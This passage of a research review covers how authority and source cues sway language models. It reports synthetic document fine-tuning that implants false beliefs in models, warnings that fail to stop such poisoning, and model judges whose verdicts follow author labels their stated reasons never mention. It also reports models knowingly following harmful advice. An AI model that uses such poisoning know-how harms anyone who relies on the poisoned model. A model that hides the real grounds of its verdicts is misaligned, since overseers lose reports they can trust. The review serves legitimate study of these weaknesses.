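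1. The model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". It also trained on separate statements giving the person behind each alias, and each statement began with one of two tags. Under the reliable tag, the statement fitted the answers, for example by saying that xyz was Cleopatra. Under the unreliable tag, it named somebody whom the answers did not fit.
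2. The model trained on statements about new aliases, this time without any questions. All of these statements were accurate, whichever tag they carried.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the statement had carried the reliable tag. Both tags were random strings of six characters, so the model can only have learned the difference in the first stage. It had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of statement equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

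Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant" and show its size only in charts, based on 20 repetitions. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. It was also larger in bigger models, and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

As a control, some of the new statements carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. The two-stage result may therefore show that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag rather than to trust the reliable one. However, the model did better with the reliable tag when the researchers combined the two stages into one.

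In another variation, which comes closer to a credibility shortcut, the researchers changed how often the tags matched the accuracy of the statements in the first stage. At 50 percent, the tags had no effect. At 95 percent, the model absorbed wrong statements under the reliable tag better than correct ones under the unreliable tag. A tag that is right 95 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 19 and deserves a lot of trust. But the model had also trained on five answers about each alias that contradicted the wrong statement, and this evidence should have outweighed the tag.

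Most of these tests concern learning during training, but in one version the researchers put each statement directly before the question, as a retrieval system would. After training, the model relied on new statements tagged as reliable and ignored those tagged as unreliable. Ordinary next-word prediction can therefore teach a model to rely on some sources in its prompt and ignore others.

The cause of the effect on learning is still uncertain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, under the reliable tag, training on a statement and training on the matching answers changed the model's weights in more similar directions, so learning the statement would also improve the answers. They could not establish what causes this similarity, and they tested the effect only on artificial datasets.

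### Web addresses as markers

A web page's address could work like the tags. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on text that was one-eighth useful artificial facts and seven-eighths junk. When the junk consisted of random facts, the models stored far fewer of the useful ones. They stored more when the useful text carried a special symbol, much as "wikipedia.org" might mark a page. Even with the symbol, the models needed 300 repetitions of each fact to store as much as they did from 100 repetitions without junk.

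"Useful" here means that a fact came up repeatedly, not that it was true. A model could learn from such a marker that a website is worth memorising, even if the site repeats the same falsehood on every page.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) later applied the idea to real text. Its method puts each page's domain name before the text for the first 90 percent of pretraining and omits it for the rest. Models trained without that last phase performed worse when the domain name was missing.

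*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a related drawback in experiments with artificial grammars. Models trained with such labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they caught up and then did better on the tasks. A model that can read the source from a label apparently gets less practice at inferring it from the text. If so, leaving web addresses out of pretraining may make a model depend more on clues such as register, though none of these studies tested that.

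### Training on false documents

Since 2025, researchers have been able to study the question with more natural text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary web pages. Safety researchers use the method to build test models with known quirks.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that Anthropic published in April 2025. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims were conceivable, such as a golfer turning down a move to another tour. Others were technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and a few were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including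 academic papers, news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

To measure belief, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, they asked a model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. They then checked whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. Most of the plausible claims held up well. The model often abandoned the absurd ones when challenged, and its activations for them remained distinguishable from those for real knowledge.

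Asserting the same claims in a prompt had a shallower effect. The model used them in its tasks but often dropped them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on news articles, textbook passages, scripts and other documents, each preceded by a block containing the fact it assumed. After this training, stating a fact in that block worked better than stating it in an ordinary prompt, but the models still gave up the belief under repeated objections more easily than a model trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact.

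Slocum and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the documents to find out which features mattered:

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Fewer contradictions of the background story | Much stronger |
| Clearer and more direct support for the claim | Much stronger |
| More realistic appearance | Little change |
| Famous, invented or no people and institutions | No difference |
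| Everyday words in place of technical language | Weaker on some tests |

Attributing a claim to a well-known institution was no more effective than attributing it to nobody. Consistent reinforcement mattered more, just as a repeated social media post outweighed a government record in the experiments of Schuster and colleagues. Technical language may have helped, but the everyday versions were often also more generic. The drop was also clearest on a test that used highly technical language, so a mismatch between the training and test wording could explain part of it.

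None of these comparisons tested academic papers against news articles, so they don't show whether genre matters. Documents of any kind worked better than plain explanatory text of the same total length. A greater variety of documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but helped it apply the claim in related tasks.

The finding that names had no effect is limited in two ways. After 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on the simpler tests, so with 40,000 a famous name could add little. The documents also all agreed with each other, whereas in the retrieval experiments, source names mattered when two texts conflicted and the model had to choose. A closer test would use a few hundred documents and have reputable and disreputable sources disagree.

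### Warnings that a document is false

If models adjusted what they learned from a text to how reliable it seems, an explicit warning should have a strong effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that somebody had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. Another notice, which attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", did no better.

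The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it cited the notice and identified them as false. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, but it still learned their claims.

This may be partly because training rewards a model for predicting every word of a document, whether or not it is true, and a warning at the top doesn't change the words that follow. In the experiment with tags, by contrast, the first stage included answers that contradicted the unreliable statements. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model learned the names in the "is" statements better, but the difference disappeared when the questions were about the people's lives.

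One kind of instruction did keep the model from believing the claim. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats with a system prompt that labeled the claim false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its normal answers, which fits the idea that models keep different personas separate. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document weakened belief but did not reliably prevent it, so a web page that reproduces a false story at length under a warning could still teach the story to a model.

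### Pretraining or preference training

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a source contradicted a model's answer, the source's reliability had almost no bearing on how much the model changed that answer. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. This suggests that pretraining did not give the models a good sense of which sources are reliable. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

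In one condition, the models first rated each source themselves. How far they then moved correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the actual reliability scores. They could act on their opinion of a source, but that opinion was often wrong. Shapira and colleagues found that models follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rises, which is compatible with this result because their prompt supplied the accuracy. The test also had a user report what the source had said, and a model might reasonably doubt that report.

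A document's register may be a more useful clue to its reliability than a model's assessment of individual sources, but a model can learn only a register's average reliability from pretraining. That average doesn't help with a subject on which one team wrote every page, as with the invented eye disease. A model's weights also stay fixed after training, so it may still treat clinical prose as reliable after people without medical training start using language models to imitate it.

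The evidence that pretraining causes models to defer to authority is weak. The Pythia experiments show that next-word prediction alone can make a model treat two sources differently, but the effect on learning was small and the tags were arbitrary. No experiment here shows a model learning to trust a scholarly tone in this way. With realistic documents, even famous institutions made no difference. Preference training alone can also create a shortcut, as in Song and colleagues' experiment with invented shops, and preferences learned from human raters might have similar effects.

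Some authority cues probably come from later training. Among the sources Shapira and colleagues tested, text presented as the official result of a lookup tool was especially persuasive. Such results are rare on ordinary web pages, and models mostly encounter them during training on tool use.

None of these studies measured deference in the same model before and after preference training. The OLMo models, which often followed the "verified source" in trivia questions, would suit such a test because their developer publishes versions from several stages of training. The test would have to present the questions as text to complete, since a model that has only been pretrained has not learned to chat. If the pretrained version followed the "verified source" as often as the finished model, preference training would not be needed to explain the deference.

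## People and models judging the same statements

The Yale experiment and its successors showed that a source's name changes how people judge a text, and models often react to names too. But the experiments used different texts, questions and sources, so they don't establish that people and models react alike. A few recent studies have given both the same task. In some, the models judged much as people did, while in others they ignored a label that misled people, or preferred the opposite source.

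### A scientist and a spiritual leader

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested whether people believe the same nonsense more readily from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two meaningless but profound-sounding statements, one of which ends "It is in refining that we are guided." One statement carried a scientist's name and the other a guru's, and participants rated the credibility of each from 1 to 7.

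The scientist's statement scored 0.70 points higher than the guru's on average, and it scored higher in every country. Hoogeveen and colleagues had predicted no overall difference, because they expected religious people to favour the guru and everyone else the scientist. The gap did shrink by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity, mostly because more religious participants rated the guru higher. At that rate, only people more than three standard deviations above average religiosity would rate the two sources equally, and very few people are that religious.

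Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave the same statements to six models in two formats. In the first, the prompt described one of 301 participants in the original study, including their country and answers about religion, and the model answered as that person. In the second, the model answered as itself. The scientist was an authority on particle physics, and the spiritual leader was an authority on world religions.

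Guan also wrote two new statements with the same sentence structure but the vocabulary of physics, such as "It is in quantizing that we are constrained." They are as meaningless as the originals. The table shows the scientist's average rating minus the spiritual leader's:

| Model | Original, as a participant | Original, as itself | Physics, as a participant | Physics, as itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
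| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −1.02 | +1.36 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.32 | −0.53 | +0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | −0.92 | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | −1.09 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.05 | −4.60 | +1.30 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.42 | −3.92 | +1.61 | −0.46 |

In Guan's data, people preferred the scientist on the original statements (+0.64). No model shared this preference, and the spiritual leader was clearly ahead in ten of the twelve cases. With the physics vocabulary, the scientist led in ten cases. Most of this change came from the spiritual leader's rating, which fell in every case, by between 0.40 and 4.60 points. The scientist's rating never rose by more than 0.89 points.

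Guan concludes that the models rate a statement higher when its register fits the speaker's role. That is often sensible, since a particle physicist has no special knowledge of faith and empathy, but an empty statement doesn't become true because it suits the speaker. When Qwen and Llama answered as themselves, they always gave the New Age statements the lowest possible rating when the speaker was the scientist, which is arguably correct, but rated the same statements between 4 and 7 when the speaker was the spiritual leader.

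The prompt asked how credible the statement was, which a model could take to mean how believable it is that this person said it. Asking whether the statement means anything would remove the ambiguity. The result may also depend on the wording of the statements, since each set has only two. Nobody has asked people to rate the physics statements, and people might also give lower ratings to a spiritual leader who talks about quantizing. People and models are known to differ only in their preference on the original statements.

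Models had trouble with such statements even without an added source. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models on statements that 198 people had already rated, and found that the models tended to overestimate how profound the statements were.

Guan's second experiment found another difference between religion and science. In a study by the psychologists Davoodi and Lombrozo, people named one of their beliefs that they could not explain. They then imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief called its explanation "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 0.61 points out of 7 for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. Models answering as the same people started with about the same confidence as those people. After the expert's remark, the models' confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for scientific beliefs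 but hardly changed for religious ones.

### Human and AI labels

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label changes how much people and models trust health advice. They took 150 health questions with answers by professionals and had GPT-4o write comparable answers. They then labeled each answer as written by a human or an AI, regardless of who wrote it. Forty people, nearly all from outside medicine, read 12 answers each while a device tracked their eyes. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

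Readers' trust depended on both the label and the text. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.80 for answers labeled as human and 3.67 for answers labeled as AI. The true author made a larger difference, with averages of 3.85 for GPT-4o and 3.62 for the professionals, although Sun and colleagues describe this effect as the smaller one. Readers trusted GPT-4o's answers labeled as AI (3.78) more than the professionals' answers labeled as human (3.67).

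Eight models rated the answers with the same questionnaire, and all of them gave an answer higher trust ratings under the human label. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but the paper shows their size only in charts. As a control, the researchers replaced the label with the meaningless "[TAG]". The models' ratings with this tag were closer to those for the human label than to those for the AI label, so the AI label seems to have lowered trust more than the human label raised it.

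The labels are described as "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated" in one place, and as "Human Professionals" and "Artificial Intelligence" in another. If participants saw the second pair, the human label also claimed professional expertise, which would have given them a better reason to trust it.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern of label effects when they tested reasoning in *Label Over Logic?*. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels at all.

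People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.59 with "AI with human assistance". They rated them higher with a human label (3.35) or "human with AI assistance" (3.37). Sound comments scored about 3.84 under every label. People who saw either human-first label also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their results did not differ significantly between any two labels. Without a label, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, a larger gap than for Gemini (1.24), GPT-5.2 (0.70) or Claude (0.66). With a human label, the gap for people shrank to about 0.5, smaller than for any of the models.

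Nahar and colleagues suggest that the effect of labels depends on the task and the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of model cannot explain why labels affected them in only one study, but the task could. An author's identity may be useful evidence about health advice that a reader cannot check, but it has no bearing on whether an argument is valid. The labels may have influenced the models only where authorship was relevant, while people were also influenced where it was not. The contrast may be weaker, because the labels did have a small overall effect on the models' ratings of the comments.

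### Attention to the label

In the eye-tracking data, people looked at the label more often when it indicated a human author, and at the answer more often when the label indicated AI. An AI label may therefore have made them check the text more closely.

Sun and colleagues looked for something similar in six open-weight models. A language model computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. The researchers took these weights from the last layer at the moment the model gave its rating, and calculated

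LogRatio = log(attention per label token / attention per answer token)

A value above zero means that tokens in the label received more attention on average than tokens in the answer. The value was above zero in every model, and it was higher with the human label than with the AI label.

A positive value does not show that the label mattered more than the answer, because the measure compares attention per token. If a 10-token label receives 5 percent of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 40 percent, each label token gets 0.5 percent and each answer token 0.2 percent. The ratio is 2.5 and its logarithm is positive, even though the answer as a whole receives eight times as much attention as the label.

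More attention to a label also doesn't always mean more trust. The meaningless "[TAG]" often received the most attention, although its trust ratings were no higher than the human label's. Sun and colleagues accept that attention only accompanies the effect and may not cause it. To test for a cause, they would have to change how the model processes the label and see whether the rating changes, as Kumar and Chopra did when they removed activation directions.

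The models' ratings were also less certain under the AI label, with higher entropy. Entropy was about the same for "[TAG]" and the human label, so the increase probably comes from the meaning of the AI label rather than the presence of a label.

### Discounting a paid recommendation

A listener should also consider why somebody is speaking. A broker may understand a fund perfectly well and still recommend a bad one for the commission. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with people and with a mathematical model of a rational listener. In that model, a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing two rewards:

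R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

R_L is what the listener gains, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The higher R is, the more likely the speaker is to make the recommendation.

Suppose a good fund is worth 1 to the listener, a bad one is worth −1, and the broker's commission is worth 1 either way. If λ is 0.8, R is 1 for the good fund and −0.6 for the bad one, so the broker will usually recommend only the good one. If λ is 0.2, R is 1 for the good fund and 0.6 for the bad one, so the broker will probably recommend both. In the second case, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change the listener's mind.

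In the experiment, speakers with different relationships to the listener, such as a stranger or a friend, recommended something in finance, real estate or medicine. They stood to gain different amounts from it. The models rated each speaker's trustworthiness and incentive, and how good the recommended option was. Wu and colleagues entered the first two ratings into the formula and checked how closely its predictions matched the third. They also compared the models' ratings of the options with people's:

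| Model | Correlation with the rational listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

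The larger non-reasoning models gave less weight to speakers with something to gain, and their ratings rose and fell with people's. The small models and the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were less consistent. However, a high correlation shows only that a model's ratings follow the order of its own assessments of the speakers. A model that overestimated every speaker's honesty, or gave all of them too much weight, could still have a high correlation.

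In another of their experiments, a player estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image, then saw another player's answer, either as advice from that player or by spying. Advice from a competitor may be a trick, so the spied answer deserves more weight. People moved their estimates 34 percent of the way towards advice and 37 percent towards spied answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave more weight to spied answers, but when they reasoned in writing first, they moved more than 60 percent of the way in three of four cases.

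*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that both people and models generally trusted competent and honest characters more, for example when deciding how much to lend them. The models' judgements were more extreme and more consistent than people's. The models also judged the components of trust separately, whereas people tended to form one overall impression of whether someone was a good person.

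The models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave three of them transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations with the rational listener ranged from −0.011 to 0.190. A reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them only to between 0.029 and 0.312. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because a transcript also describes the product, and a listener should use that information even though the formula omits it. The study didn't have people rate these advertisements, so it isn't clear that people would have followed the formula any better.

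### Records and bad advice

Wu and colleagues tested motives and left competence to later work. Guan's third experiment gave models direct evidence of competence. In a fictional village, two men forecast the state of the river for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times, and the prompt included the full record. The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely a claim was to be true when one or the other man made it.

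For a new forecast that is as likely to be true as false, a rational listener would answer about 90 for the better forecaster and 50 for the other, a gap of 40 points. Qwen's gap was 41.1 and Claude Sonnet's 37.8, while GPT-5's was 19.3 and Llama's 15.5. GPT-5 may have misread the record, since on average it recalled only about 14 correct forecasts for the better forecaster. With that count, the expected gap would be about 21 points.

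Five of the models also rated claims about hidden natural causes, such as the origin of a fever, 18 to 30 points higher when they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual causes, the difference was at most 5.8 points. This limit is reasonable, because skill at predicting rivers doesn't show any knowledge of spirits. The models also rated claims about spiritual causes close to zero, which left little room for a difference. When Guan asked them to answer as villagers who took spirits for granted, those ratings rose, but in four of the five models the better forecaster still had more influence on ratings of natural causes than of spiritual ones. In Qwen, that gap disappeared.

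A model may recognise bad advice and still follow it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks such as finding a safe download or choosing a marketplace listing that was not a scam. A second model gave them advice that was either helpful or deliberately harmful. Harmful advice cut their success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. On these figures, taking the advice raises the average success rate only if the adviser is helpful more than about two-thirds of the time.

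The same models rated the recommended action on a scale from −1 to 1, giving harmful advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. They could usually tell harmful advice from helpful advice, but did not use that distinction when they acted. Robinson and colleagues recovered most of the loss by having the model choose an action without seeing the advice, rate the advised action separately, and keep a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness. This raised success under harmful advice by 36.4 points, compared with 18.1 for a simple warning. Both methods also made the models reject good advice, which lowered success with a helpful adviser by 17.2 and 15.6 points respectively. People did not attempt these tasks, so the results don't show whether they would have been harder to mislead.

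### Why "models inherit human bias" is too simple

Models match people best on the broad direction of an effect, such as giving less weight to a speaker with something to gain. A rational listener does the same, so this isn't a bias. Both people and models also trust health advice less when it has an AI label, and Sun and colleagues cautiously warn that training on human preferences may pass on such reactions to labels. Human preferences cannot explain why models favour a spiritual leader over a scientist, because people favour the scientist. The three models in Nahar's study also didn't show people's tendency to excuse fallacies that have a human label.

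Models also learn from what people write, which can differ from how people judge. Guan points out that spiritual vocabulary usually appears with spiritual speakers, and technical vocabulary with scientists. A model could learn these pairings without learning people's general deference to scientists. Its preference for the spiritual leader would then come from human writing, even though human readers don't share it. Guan also suggests that the preference may arise because developers train models to treat religious belief with respect. Comparing models before and after that training would help separate the two explanations.

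The difference matters to researchers who use models in place of survey participants. If they had run the Einstein effect study on Guan's simulated participants, four of the six models would have produced the opposite result, and the other two would have shown no effect.

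## Invented references and author labels in graded answers

Model judges are used in place of human graders. The judge's prompt contains instructions, a question and one or two answers, and often asks for a short explanation of the verdict. Researchers often prefer to show two answers, because a judge scoring a single answer has little to compare it with unless the prompt includes a correct one.

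References and author labels can both give the judge authority cues. A system under test can put references in its own answer, but whoever sets up the test usually adds the author labels.

### Verdicts that would have changed anyway

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built CALM, an early benchmark that tests judges for 12 biases. For the authority test, they took 150 pairs of answers from preference data and had a language model invent a reference for one answer in each pair. One of their examples cites page 143 of a made-up book on comparing decimals to support the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. Six judges compared each pair with and without the reference.

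The result that other work tends to cite is the robustness rate. ChatGPT kept 66.2 percent of its verdicts, which sounds as if the reference had changed a third of them. To allow for random changes, Ye and colleagues also had each judge repeat the unaltered comparison, and called the share of matching verdicts the consistency rate:

robustness rate = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

consistency rate = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ′]

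Here |D| is the number of pairs, yᵢ is the first verdict on pair i, ŷᵢ is the verdict with the reference added, and yᵢ′ is the verdict when the judge simply gets the same prompt again. The difference between the two rates is a rough estimate of what the reference did:

| Judge | Same verdict with a reference added (%) | Same verdict when asked again (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2 | 90.6 | 24.4 |
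| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 92.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9 | 90.4 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6 | 88.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5 | 91.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6 | 85.6 | 1.0 |

Out of 150 verdicts, ChatGPT changed about 51 with the reference and would have changed about 14 without it, so the effect is real. GPT-4-Turbo changed about 23 and would have changed about 22. References therefore had almost no measurable effect on it, although its 84.6 percent figure, quoted alone, suggests that they swayed it in one case out of seven. Claude 3.5's five-point difference could also be chance, because there were so few pairs. Small differences are even less certain because the repeat rate appears to cover the whole collection of 439 preference pairs, not just the 150 in the authority test.

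The robustness rate counts changes in either direction, so a judge that marks an answer down because its reference looks fake gets the same score as one that marks it up. The 24 points for ChatGPT therefore measure how much the references affected its judgments, without showing whether it favored answers that had them.

Invented books and quotations affected the judges' verdicts more than invented web addresses did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and models encounter them often. A bare address also gives no author, title or page number, so it looks less scholarly.

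The answers in these pairs were often close in quality. On a separate set of mathematics and science questions, where the difference in quality was clearer, the same judges repeated at least 97 percent of their verdicts. Ye and colleagues did not test references on those questions, but they suggest that biases affect verdicts less when one answer is much better than the other.

### Swapping the author's label

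In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) changed only the author labels in the prompt. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. A line after the two texts gave each a label, such as "written by a human expert in the field". Six judges compared every pair, then compared it again with the labels swapped.

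The verdict shift is how much more often, in percentage points, the judge picks the first text when that text has the favoured label than when the other text has it. Only GPT-4o on ELI5 was tested with the expert label. An earlier version of the study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the underlying rates. GPT-4o picked the first answer 62 percent of the time when it was labelled as coming from an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, and 44 percent when the labels were reversed, a shift of 18 points. Replacing "expert" with "human" reduced the shift to 7 points.

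Unlike CALM's measure, this one shows the direction of a net preference, because changes towards and against a label cancel out. The judges also ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness. But a shift of 7 points in 100 pairs can come from seven changed verdicts, so the small shifts are uncertain.

The labels "educated" and "uneducated" had much larger effects, especially on stories. The table shows the verdict shift in points for the LitBench stories, and the share of explanations that mentioned the label:

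| Judge | Shift to "educated" | Mentioned education (%) | Shift to "human" over AI | Mentioned human or AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3.0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13.0 | 25 | 0 |

The study had no neutral label, but its labels for the author's gender are nearly as good a control. They added the same kind of sentence to the prompt and shifted verdicts by at most 6 points in either direction, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself explain the larger shifts.

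An expert label on a factual answer is fair evidence if the judge cannot check the facts. The education label on a story is harder to defend, because the judge can read the whole story and the author's schooling does not make the prose better. Qwen3 shifted by 74 points, so the labels must have determined the outcome of at least 74 of the 100 comparisons.

### Code by experts and beginners

Neither study can say how many verdicts became wrong, because nobody knows for certain which story or explanation is better. Computer code does have right answers. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginners' programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and asked models whether each solution was correct. They then added a one-line comment at the top that did not affect how the code ran. These are the results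 for Python, as the percentage of solutions that the judge called correct:

| Comment | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, wrong code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| Written by an expert | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| Written by a beginner | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |

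Claiming to be an expert hardly mattered. Admitting to being a beginner mattered more, and the bare words "correct code" mattered most. Similarly, in the experiments on sycophancy, a user's opinion influenced models but the user's claimed expertise did not. In both cases the person claiming expertise benefits from the claim, whereas the labels on the forum answers seemed to come from the person running the comparison. A beginner's admission is more believable because it doesn't help the author.

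The comments made the judges more or less lenient without making them much worse at telling correct code from wrong code. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong code stayed between 40 and 51 points. A ranking of programs would hardly change if every program had the same comment, but it would be distorted if only some did. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem, because the "correct code" comment raised Claude's average accuracy across correct and wrong Python solutions from 72.5 to 74.1 percent by offsetting its tendency to reject correct code.

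### Reading the judge's reasons

One way to audit a judge is to look for bad reasons in its explanations, and this could work for references. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which a judge gave an answer's citations as its reason for favouring that answer, even though the citations were fake. These cases are illustrations, and the study does not measure how often this happened.

An auditor reading a model's explanations would miss the influence of most author labels. Marioriyad and colleagues call the share of explanations that mention a label the cue acknowledgement rate. When GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 points towards the expert, the rate was zero. Claude 3 Haiku mentioned education in 1.5 percent of its explanations of story verdicts, although the education label moved those verdicts by 65 points. The auditor would find only comments on clarity and style.

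Mentioning a label in an explanation does not prove that the label affected the verdict. On the ELI5 answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25 percent, but their verdicts shifted by only 3 and 0 points. Both judges mentioned education in even more of their ELI5 explanations (76 and 58 percent), but much less often on stories. The other four judges never went above 7 percent.

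The judges may have acknowledged references more readily than author labels because references sound like a more acceptable reason for a preference. References are part of the answer, so praising them sounds like good grading, while preferring a story because its author went to university does not. The prompt also asked only for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, which invites comments on the text. The judges might have admitted to the label if asked about it directly. In CALM, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 correctly identified authority bias in 84 percent of cases when Ye and colleagues asked them to look for bias in judging prompts.

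Swapping the labels and counting the changed verdicts avoids the problem, since it does not depend on the judge's self-reports. It requires only a second run of each comparison.

### Famous authors and weak CVs

Scientific reviewing is a harder case because reviewers often know who wrote a paper and have long worried that this influences them. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, asked four models to mark abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, from the clarity of the research question to grammar. They used 500 abstracts from five fields and had Llama 3 8B, one of the four models, invent two CVs for each first author, one impressive and one not. For another 1,000 abstracts, they named a famous researcher in the field as the first author.

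The weak CVs had the most consistent effect, which was to lower marks. The drop was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral-8x7B, although an impressive CV did not significantly change either model's marks. Famous names raised marks in several fields, particularly with Llama 3 70B. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected overall. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may hold more information about authors and institutions, but that cannot explain the effect of the invented CVs, which the prompt supplied in full.

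Many abstracts already had top marks, so a good CV could not raise them. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore based their detailed results on the lowest-scoring tenth when they looked for a rise and the highest-scoring tenth when they looked for a fall. Selecting abstracts this way can produce a rise or fall even if the CVs have no effect. Some abstracts are in the bottom tenth partly because of how the model happened to react to that exact prompt, so almost any change to the prompt, even adding irrelevant text, would tend to raise their marks. Marks in the top tenth would tend to fall for the same reason. Adding a neutral text of the same length instead of a CV would have shown how large this effect is. Impressive CVs barely raised marks from Claude and Mixtral, which suggests that the problem is small in those two models, though it could be larger near the top of the scale, where marks can only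 go down.

Another gap in the test of famous names is that its baseline named no author, so part of the effect may come from having any name on the abstract. A comparison with an unknown researcher's name would isolate the effect of fame.

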